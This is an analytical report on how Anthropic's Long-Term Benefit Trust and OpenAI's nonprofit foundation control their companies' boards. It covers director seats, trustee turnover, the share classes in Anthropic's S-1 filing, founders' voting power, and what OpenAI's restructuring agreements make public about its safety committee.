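| April 14, 2026 | | Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joins |
| May 22, 2026 | | Kreps leaves |

The Trust first elected a director about eight months later than originally planned. Hastings was the second director publicly identified as the Trust's choice, and Anthropic announced his appointment ten months after the Trust gained the right to a second seat. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust "now make up a majority of the Board". By then the Trust had been entitled to a majority for 17 months.

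The Trust's right to elect directors didn't by itself oblige it to elect them by a deadline. The trustees may have wanted time to find good candidates, or been content with the board as it was. But Anthropic didn't explain the delays, and a reader who relied on the phase-in dates would have thought the Trust had elected more directors than had been announced.

Anthropic had said the Trust appointed Kreps and Hastings, but its announcement about Liddell said only that stockholders and the Trust elect the board, not which of them had chosen him. Two months later the board had seven members. Three of them (Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan) were publicly known to be the Trust's choices, so Anthropic's claim that the Trust had appointed a majority could be true only if it had also appointed a fourth.

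The fourth Trust-controlled seat could have been Liddell's or that of Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Some outsiders believed that control of Amodei's seat had passed from common stockholders to the Trust in November 2024, and that the Trust had left her in place. Either explanation gives the Trust four of the seven directors. The difference matters for independence, because with Liddell the Trust had picked four people from outside the company, while with Amodei its majority included a senior executive.

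The majority lasted about five weeks. When Kreps resigned, six directors remained, and three of them were the Trust's under either explanation. The seat was still empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous writer on the online forum LessWrong. Under the charter, the chief executive breaks ties if they are a director and have no conflict of interest in the vote. So during the vacancy, Dario Amodei could have won a contested vote against all three of the Trust's directors with the support of the other two.

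### The trustees

The Trust itself was often short of members.

| Trustee | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | September 2023 | |
| Kanika Bahl | September 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | September 2023 | January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | September 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | September 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank | June 2025 | |
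| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs, Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | |

Going by these dates, the Trust had all five trustees for only about its first three months. It had three for more than a year after Christiano left, including at both the July and November 2024 milestones. Outsiders didn't know how many trustees had to agree on an appointment, so they couldn't tell whether two people were enough to choose a director.

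Anthropic did explain the first two departures. Matheny left to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic said the trustees would elect replacements in due course, but the first replacement, Fontaine, joined 18 months after Matheny left. None of the trustees who have joined since 2023 is an AI researcher by profession, although Anthropic had originally listed AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise.

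In January 2026 Anthropic announced that Cuéllar was joining and that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms". Both had served since the Trust's founding in 2023, which is longer than a single one-year term, so the trustees must have renewed their terms at some point. Anthropic didn't mention a renewal in the announcement.

Anthropic announced that Cuéllar was stepping down as a trustee to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Someone who only compared the January and late October lists of trustees could miss this explanation. The Trust was to choose a successor "under its normal process". Reuters covered the appointment on August 4 and said Cuéllar would report to Daniela Amodei (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*).

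Cuéllar, whose job as a trustee was to be independent of Anthropic, had therefore joined its management after less than seven months. In that time the Trust had appointed Narasimhan, and perhaps Liddell, to the board. Anthropic didn't say when it began discussing the job with Cuéllar, so readers of the announcements couldn't tell whether those discussions overlapped with the Trust's decisions. It also didn't say whether Cuéllar had stayed out of any decisions the Trust made during them.

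Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs filled one of the two empty places on October 21, making the trustees Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs. Cuéllar's place was still vacant.

### What was still missing in October 2026

Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026 as it prepared to sell stock to the public. The new version gave common stockholders two of the seven board seats, voting preferred stockholders one, and the Trust four. From this allocation, loops concluded by elimination that the Trust's fourth director was more likely Liddell, because the two Amodeis fit naturally into the common stockholders' seats.

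The same analysis cast doubt on how informative the percentages from 2024 had ever been. The amended charter had no provision that let other stockholders override the Trust. They could convert the Trust's stock into ordinary shares only with the Trust's agreement and supermajority approval from several classes of stock. The failsafe that Anthropic had described in 2023 therefore had to be elsewhere, presumably in the Trust Agreement, which might set different percentages.

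Two other private contracts could have limited the Trust. One was the Voting Agreement. Under the charter, the Trust's entry into this agreement didn't count as a transfer of its stock, which implies that the Trust was a party. The agreement might have covered only routine matters, or it might have required the Trust to elect particular people, as the secret agreement at the fictional Quillon did.

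The other was the Investors' Rights Agreement. Under earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions, listed only in that agreement, could need approval from either the preferred stockholders' director or at least 61% of the board. A Trust majority of three directors out of five would have been 60%, just short of the threshold. The list could have covered only minor financial matters, or it could have included dismissing the chief executive. The September amendment removed the rule from the charter, but loops thought the private agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

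Outsiders could also learn how many votes the co-founders would control. Reuters had seen a copy of the stock-market filing in late September, and its report, which Ya Libnan published as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), revealed that the co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes through a new company. If the old 85% threshold survived, the founders could block any attempt to override the Trust, but they would need the support of holders of about another 35% of the votes to override it themselves. Without seeing the Trust Agreement, outsiders could not tell whether the threshold would survive.

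Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article by Theo Francis, reported that the Trust's terms were still undisclosed on October 22. It described the Trust as able to block important company decisions. But as loops read the charter, the trustees were entitled only to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model, and would then have to rely on the directors they had elected to stop those actions. After three years of public discussion, careful readers still couldn't tell whether the trustees had a veto. Less than a week later the full filing was public, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reported that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

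## What did Anthropic's stock-market filing reveal, and what did it leave out?

Anthropic filed its S-1 with the SEC on October 26, 2026. It released the Trust Agreement with the filing, three years after first describing the Trust, along with a second agreement for the company through which the co-founders vote. Readers could now see how Anthropic divides power between its trustees, founders and employees, but not how the trustees had used their power.

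### The filing and its exhibits

Anthropic amended the S-1 at least twice before the sale. According to the investor guide *Anthropic IPO* (2026), the company announced a price range of $70 to $78 a share on November 10, set the price at $83 on November 18, and began trading on the Nasdaq and filed the final prospectus on November 19. The first version of the S-1 left the price and the number of shares blank but already described the classes of stock and the Trust's role.

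The S-1 came with 33 exhibits. Rijo (2026) went through them on the day of the filing in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Five of the exhibits are charter and bylaw documents. Others include an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement, and financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom. The Trust Agreement and the founders' agreement are Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2.

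Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts, including chip prices, the revenue targets behind some of Google's funding, and the amounts of computing capacity behind Amazon's. It cites the SEC's redaction rule for each omission. Rijo's examples are all commercial terms, and none comes from the Trust Agreement.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's common stock into five classes. Two give their holders a share of the profits, and the other three carry only voting rights.

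| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary stockholders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes most directors, but has no vote on general matters | No |
| F | The co-founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
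| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General matters include electing the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, counts three of these on a board of seven, with the Trust choosing the other four. The founders can fill those three seats without anyone else's support.

Anthropic has only one Class F share, and its number of votes changes so that it always has 50.1% of the total. If holders of Class A stock have 1,000 votes between them, the Class F share has about 1,004. If Anthropic then issues another 500 Class A shares, the Class F share's votes rise to about 1,506. A pension fund with a tenth of all the Class A stock would have just under 5% of the general vote. The co-founders sold about $2 billion of their own stock in the offering, which did not reduce the Class F share's 50.1%.

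Amazon and Google have a much smaller share of the votes than of the stock. According to Zinner, they held 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering, all of it Class N. These shares generally become Class A if the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. The buyer's votes would then dilute those of other Class A holders, but the founders would keep their majority.

#### The Trust's four seats

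The S-1's cover page qualifies the Trust's power in two ways. It says the Trust can "generally" elect and remove its directors, and it promises the Trust a majority of the "authorized" board.

The first qualification probably refers to a condition Zinner found in the final prospectus, which requires an additional approval for one of the Trust's four seats. The trustees can therefore fill only three of the seven board seats on their own, the same number as the founders. If whoever holds that approval right rejected every candidate for the fourth seat, the board could split three to three. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive would usually have broken the tie.

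The second qualification means that the Trust is promised a majority of seats, but not always a majority of the serving directors. A vacancy can reduce its share to half, as happened when Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026.

Zinner says the Trust gained the right to four seats in February 2026, the month Chris Liddell joined the board. This supports loops' conclusion that Liddell was the Trust's fourth director.

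Trust-appointed directors also hold some of the board's main oversight jobs. Reed Hastings is the lead independent director, and Liddell and Vas Narasimhan make up a new safety and risk committee, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

### When the founders disagree or leave

The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a majority of the founders who remain decide how to vote the Class F share, so no single founder controls it. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders.

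With all seven founders in place, any four who agree can control the general vote. If three leave and the other four split evenly over a stockholder proposal, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. A proposal favoured by 60% of Class A votes would also get 60% of the Class F votes, and would pass just as it would if the Class F share didn't exist. Ordinary investors therefore have the most influence when the founders are divided.

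Even then, Dario Amodei may have more say than the other founders. Among the exhibits, Rijo found two irrevocable proxies in which charities that own Anthropic stock give their votes to Amodei, the chief executive. If those shares are Class A, he would help decide how a deadlocked Class F share votes. At the fictional company Birch, only a charity's independent vote kept the trust from being abolished, and these two charities have given up their independent votes.

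KSL reports that once most of the co-founders have gone and the Class F share has ended, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. With seven directors, the groups might have two, two and three members, and only one group would face election each year. Companies once used staggered boards like this to resist hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually, which makes directors more responsive to stockholders.

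Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust "will run Anthropic" at that point. This slightly overstates its power, because the trustees have no authority over management. But nobody else would have a guaranteed majority of any kind, and the Trust would still elect four directors.

Anthropic has also planned for the Trust losing its Class T stock, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, even if the stock went to someone with no commitment to the mission. That protection is limited because only stockholders could sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests, and the new holder of the Class T stock could elect directors who interpreted that duty as they liked.

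### What the trustees can do

The Trust has five seats, and one was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, has been a trustee since 2023.

Before appointing a trustee, the Trust must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. In 2023, Morley and colleagues had described a duty to consult the directors and the chief executive. The committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Anthropic can include her because it is a controlled company and doesn't need a fully independent nominating committee. An executive the Trust is supposed to oversee will therefore learn in advance who the trustees want to appoint. How much this matters depends on the committee's powers. The trustees could ignore the committee if it could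 only comment, but if it could refer a disputed choice to a vote of employees, the notice would be the first step towards a veto.

The S-1 also supports loops' view that the trustees have no veto over company decisions. According to Popular AI, it expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so they can influence the company only through the directors they elect and the advice they give. A trustee who objected to a model's release would need to persuade at least some of the board.

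The table compares the questions that were open before the filing with what is now known.

| Open question | Position after the filing |
|---|---|
| How many directors does the Trust elect? | Four of seven, with an additional approval for one of them |
| How do trustees take office? | Majority vote of existing trustees, after notice to a board committee |
| Can trustees veto company decisions? | They have no authority over daily management or strategy |
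| Who can override the Trust? | Founders and employees acting together, according to Mowshowitz |
| Who can take the trustees to court? | A matter for the Trust Agreement, which Reuters' account of the governance plan doesn't discuss |
| Does another contract bind the Trust's votes? | The old Voting Agreement isn't among the exhibits that Rijo lists, but a stockholders' agreement is |

The last answer is more reassuring than it looks, because stockholders in a start-up usually write their voting agreement to end when the company lists, and Anthropic's may have ended the same way. Anthropic also had to disclose in the prospectus any promise like the one at Quillon.

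### Can founders and employees overrule the Trust?

Mowshowitz claims that the founders will largely run Anthropic through the Class F share, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the Trust. If this is right, the Trust keeps its board majority only as long as the founders and employees allow it. They might try to overrule the trustees in three ways, but the first two seem unavailable.

The founders can't use an ordinary stockholder vote to replace the Trust's directors, because the Class F share's 50.1% vote doesn't count in the election of Class T directors.

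Changing the charter would also be difficult. The founders alone can supply the stockholder majority for an amendment, but it also needs a board resolution and a separate class vote. The Trust's directors could block the resolution if all four seats were full, and the Trust could block the class vote because it holds all the Class T stock.

That leaves the Trust Agreement. An override by founders and employees would most likely be a new version of the stockholder "failsafe" that Anthropic described in 2023, with Class E stock giving employees their vote. Popular AI describes Class E as a vote on specified protections, which fits this reading.

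Anthropic needed to revise the failsafe in any case, because the thresholds in its earlier charter relied partly on preferred stockholders, and preferred stock normally turns into common stock when a company lists. If employees have taken the investors' place, neither Amazon nor a hedge fund that builds up a large stake can help abolish the Trust. That would protect the trustees from investors who want higher profits, but it would protect them less from the founders, since most of the other voters work for the founders.

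Much then depends on whether employees would stand up to the founders. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave in (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's staff might do the same if the Trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei. But they might side with the Trust if the founders wanted to abandon a safety commitment that had drawn many employees to the company. Employees who leave in protest and join a rival lose their Class E stock, so they can no longer vote.

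OpenAI's example also suggests that a formal vote may add less to employees' power than it appears to, because the staff of any AI company can pressure its board by threatening to leave. But a vote has rules, and it lets employees support the trustees as well as oppose them.

Mowshowitz's reading therefore seems plausible as a description of a reserve power, but it doesn't mean that the founders choose the Trust's directors day to day. The list of takeaways containing the claim names the voters but gives no percentages. The trustees would be fairly secure if 85% of employees had to agree, but if a bare majority were enough, they might worry about every unpopular decision.

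### What the documents can't show

The Trust Agreement sets out the trustees' powers but doesn't record their decisions. Outsiders don't know why the Trust took ten months to fill its second board seat, or when Anthropic began discussing a job with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was then a trustee. They also don't know whether the company has ever refused the trustees information, or whether the trustees have disagreed with one another. No securities rule requires the Trust to publish its minutes.

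The redacted contracts also matter here because they affect how much money Anthropic could lose if the board put safety first. Some of Google's funding depends on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, and Anthropic has blacked out the figures. If the directors were considering delaying a new model by three months, they would know whether the delay might cause Anthropic to miss a target and lose access to the money, but the public would not. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release "survives a missed revenue target", but they can't do that properly without knowing the targets.

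Broadcom's contract shows more of how a supplier could pressure Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic instead of rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but 13% during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Zinner points out that these contracts give suppliers rights that their nonvoting shares don't, but that this doesn't show suppliers have used those rights to influence Anthropic.

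The listing has also eased some of this pressure. Google bought about $10 billion of stock alongside the offering, so half of the $20 billion in conditional financing that Anthropic could still draw from Google is now cash with no conditions attached. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale. But about $70.7 billion of its roughly $900 billion in contractual commitments falls due in the year after September 2026, so the pressure to keep revenue growing is likely to return.

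### How Anthropic measures public benefit

Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". According to the article, Google featured the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it.

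Anthropic's main answer is Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it plans to repeat every year. Delaware law would have let it report half as often, and only to stockholders. The report assesses progress under five headings, or "pillars":

- The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
- AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law.
- AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
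- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
- AI's benefits are shared by everyone.

These conditions describe the whole world, so they are hard to use as tests of one company. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* web page says the third pillar includes democracies keeping their lead in AI. They could keep it because of Anthropic's work, a rival's work, or export controls. They could also lose it in a year when Anthropic did everything it had promised.

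In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes of Anthropic's progress, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." The examples that follow include health workers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in their response to Ebola, and security specialists who used it to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in software. Some of these claims are specific enough for outsiders to check. But a company that cared only about profit could list many of the same examples, because they describe good uses of a product that Anthropic profits from selling. They don't help a reader judge how the board behaves when profit and the mission conflict. To show that, the report would need to describe decisions that cost the company money, how much they cost, and who made them.

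The report closes with two pages of commentary from the Trust. This gives the trustees a regular place to address the public. Previously, outsiders had to rely on announcements of who was joining and leaving. The commentary is still short, and it appears in a document that the company publishes about itself. It would be most useful to outsiders if the trustees reported on their own work, such as how often they met, what information they asked for and whether they got it.

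#### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund for public causes, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing, the first 5% would be worth $75 billion.

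This is easier to measure than the five pillars, and the stock has an obvious cost to other stockholders. But outsiders may learn less about the fund than about an ordinary foundation. Anthropic set up the fund as a limited liability company that it wholly owns, which it said would let it switch between different kinds of giving. Unlike a charity, a wholly owned company generally doesn't have to publish a tax return, so the public will depend on what Anthropic chooses to report and on any disclosures that securities law requires. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's stock for lobbying or political donations.

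### How investors and scholars reacted

Investors bought the stock readily. Anthropic priced it above the range it had first announced, and the shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, about 7% higher than the offer price. So the governance terms didn't put off enough buyers to hurt the sale. It's hard to tell from this whether investors liked those terms, because they were also buying a stake in a fast-growing company.

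Investors have also seen similar structures at other companies. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with several, including the New York Times. A family trust there holds most of a special class of stock that elects about 70% of the directors, and the family presents this as protection for the newspaper's independence. Anthropic's trustees have no family fortune in the company, which removes one motive to put profit first but also means they lose nothing if the stock falls.

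The corporate governance scholar Fried has raised this objection to a similar body, the independent board that guards the social mission of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Ben & Jerry's kept the board when the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the business. Fried told Fortune in June 2026, before Anthropic's filing, that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted, no matter how much damage" they did to Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. Several American states had withdrawn almost $1 billion in pension money from Unilever. An override by founders and employees would partly answer Fried by giving people with a stake in the company a way to stop trustees who went too far. It would also make the Trust less useful to anyone who hopes the trustees will resist the founders.

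Other critics worry that the guardians will do too little. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asks who would get to say no if commercial interests and safety collided, and points to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman but could not keep him out. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust still looks like a general good-governance body with too little focus on AI safety, and the trustees' professional backgrounds fit that description.

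Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic used the S-1 to play down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Anthropic had a legal reason to be careful, since investors can sue if a registration statement is misleading. But if Mowshowitz is right, stockholders may feel misled when the board first gives up a lot of revenue for the mission.

Opinions differ on how soon that might happen. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burns through billions of dollars. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable, pointing to positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A profitable company can more easily afford to delay a model. Its directors would still have to decide how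 long a delay the mission justified, and the public might learn only that the model was late.

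## What is public about OpenAI's boards, and who made it public?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Outsiders know the terms of that control mainly because the attorneys general of California and Delaware published their conditions for letting OpenAI reorganise in October 2025. OpenAI publishes the names of its board members, but in September 2026 it still hadn't released several documents that define the powers of the Foundation's safety committee.

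### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI quoted that promise on its website but kept the full agreement private, according to Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the restructuring. The full agreement would have shown what the nonprofit could make the subsidiary do. For six years, outsiders had to rely on extracts the company chose, much as they relied on Anthropic's descriptions of its trust.

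In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business and making the nonprofit a separate philanthropy. It changed course the following May. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would "remain in control" of the business, in a letter now on the writer Gwern's website. But it had published few details of what that control would mean. Not For Private Gain cited press reports that OpenAI hadn't yet decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the new company's directors.

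OpenAI's *Our structure*, a page on its website, gives a fuller account. In June 2026 the page listed the Foundation's directors and stated that the Foundation appoints the company's whole board and can replace directors at any time. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. OpenAI said it put nearly the same people on both boards "to avoid fragmented governance".

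OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, which announced the restructuring, called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Outsiders could not check that claim in October 2025, because Anthropic's Trust Agreement was private, and so was the contract that was to give OpenAI's safety committee its power over the company.

### Tax returns and charity filings

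OpenAI's nonprofit has to describe its mission in its yearly tax return. In the return for 2016, it said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", a promise it had dropped by 2018. In the return for 2023, its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the next year's return, it was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most work, "benefits all of humanity". Fortune counted six changes in nine years and highlighted the removal of "safely".

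The shorter wording in the tax return doesn't show that the directors gave up a legal commitment to safety, because a tax return only summarises the mission and the binding version is in the nonprofit's charter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI.

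In the returns, OpenAI also used to say that the public could see its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements on request. Wired asked for them in December 2023 and reported the next month that OpenAI had supplied only a limited financial statement and said its policy had changed. A nonprofit can lawfully stop releasing its current bylaws on request, but the change left outsiders with old ones. Bylaws from January 2016, which journalists had quoted a few weeks earlier, let a majority of the directors add or remove a board member. Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had since amended that rule.

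### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the firm's report. According to the summary, the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

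Without the report, outsiders couldn't see which incidents the lawyers had examined or why those incidents didn't justify dismissal. The board that issued the summary also had an interest in the outcome, since it returned Altman to his seat at the same time.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who had left, gave some examples on a podcast in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. Bret Taylor, the new chair, answered by pointing to the conclusions of the law firm's report, which was private and which the public knew only through OpenAI's summary.

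### Evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped pay for its early work, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Witnesses in the case had to testify under oath. In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified about a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors before the vote. In it, he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. These were one colleague's accusations, but the public learned far more about the directors' reasons from them than from the board's statement.

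The trial in spring 2026 also produced the best evidence of how the Foundation uses its power over safety. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He recalled no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, found this encouraging but noted that the public still doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

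Taylor's testimony was less reassuring. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The nonprofit is supposed to be able to overrule the company on safety, which is more than grantmaking, though it doesn't need its own research laboratory to oversee the company.

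### The restructuring agreements

OpenAI made 20 commitments to the attorneys general, most of them to both states. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives California's version in full. OpenAI needs the attorney general's written consent to end the agreement, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. Ordinarily, only stockholders can hold a public benefit corporation to its mission, so the agreement gives the public an unusual advocate in the attorney general.

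#### Power over directors

The agreement gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them, but it doesn't call the removal power "sole". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reports that the company's charter also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

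With nine directors on the company's board, stockholders could remove three a year, and the Foundation would choose their replacements. Stockholders would struggle to remove directors against the Foundation's wishes. If every share carried one vote, the stockholders other than the Foundation and Microsoft had 47% of the votes when the restructuring closed, well short of the two-thirds required, so they would have needed Microsoft's help. A funding round in March 2026 may have reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22%, but they would probably still need Microsoft's help.

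These rights last as long as the Foundation holds its special Class N stock, which only the Foundation's board can decide to give up. The greater weakness may be that the boards overlap, so a Foundation director who thinks the company's board has neglected the mission will usually sit on that board too.

#### Decisions that need written approval

While it holds Class N stock, the Foundation must approve six kinds of action in writing before the company can:

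- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the mission in its charter
- agree to a merger, a sale of the company or a sale of its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create or issue other stock that votes on directors, with some exceptions for Class B common stock
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N stock

The list protects the structure and leaves most business decisions to the company. It gives the Foundation no veto over military contracts, budgets or the choice of chief executive, though the Foundation could replace directors whose decisions it disliked.

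According to the agreement, "definitive documents" describe these approval rights further. The most important of these, the company's charter, became public when OpenAI filed it in Delaware on October 28, 2025, a day after the date on California's agreement, so outsiders can read the approval rights in their binding form.

#### Safety and security decisions

On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This is stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance the two. The rule is in the public charter, so OpenAI can't remove it in secret.

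The rule's scope is harder to establish. Suppose the directors could delay a model by three months for further testing, at a cost of $2 billion in revenue. They couldn't reject the delay to protect stockholders' profits. But they might argue that the $2 billion would pay for safety research and so serve the mission, or that launch timing is a commercial question. The agreement covers everything the safety committee decides, but doesn't otherwise define a safety or security issue. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule doesn't expressly extend to decisions such as lobbying, where profit and the mission may also conflict.

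When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May of that year, Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations to the full board. That September it became an oversight committee led by Kolter, without Altman. The restructuring agreements keep it within the nonprofit and let it order safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

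Two private documents define the rest of its authority. One is a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on September 15, 2024. The other is a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security, consistent with its practice before the restructuring. OpenAI must give the contract to California's attorney general but doesn't have to publish it. Outsiders who don't know the contract's terms or the earlier practice can't tell whether the committee must approve every major model or only those that managers send to it.

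The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but can observe all its board and committee meetings. The chair also receives the information the company's directors regularly get and anything else they are given about safety. This is a stronger right to information than Anthropic's trustees had under the Trust as described in 2023, when Anthropic could refuse clearly unreasonable requests. But if managers don't report a problem to the directors, the clause doesn't entitle the chair to hear about it.

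#### Advance notice to the attorneys general

The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice doesn't count as filed until it includes all material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the transaction and charge the reasonable cost to the Foundation.

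This is a right to be told, and it includes no express veto. An attorney general who objected could still go to court before the deal closed. The public might know nothing about it until then, because the agreement doesn't require either side to publish a notice. Senior company managers must also be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year, with no duty to report publicly on what they discuss.

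### The documents outsiders still lacked

By September 2026, OpenAI's charter covered many of the questions that the restructuring agreements had left to other documents, but the committee's papers had not been made public.

| Document | What it would show | Public by September 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Company charter | Class N rights, removal of directors, the mission-only rule | Yes, since October 2025 |
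| Written consent of September 2024 | The safety committee's authority | No |
| Contract on the committee's approval right | Which company decisions the committee must approve | No |
| Support and Services Agreement | How the company provides staff and technology to the Foundation | No |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | How directors should handle outside interests | Details undisclosed |
| Annual report on the mission | The company's account of its progress | None published |

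The Support and Services Agreement matters because the committee's members are part-time directors. It requires the company to provide the resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive.

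OpenAI also hasn't disclosed the full terms of the Foundation's warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The warrant could make the Foundation much richer, but Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it also rewards the Foundation for favouring speed. Outsiders can't judge how strong that incentive is without knowing how many shares are at stake.

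### Did a second director leave the company's board?

By late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, the Foundation was to have at least two directors who weren't on the company's board. This commitment should have been easy to check. Kolter was already one such director.

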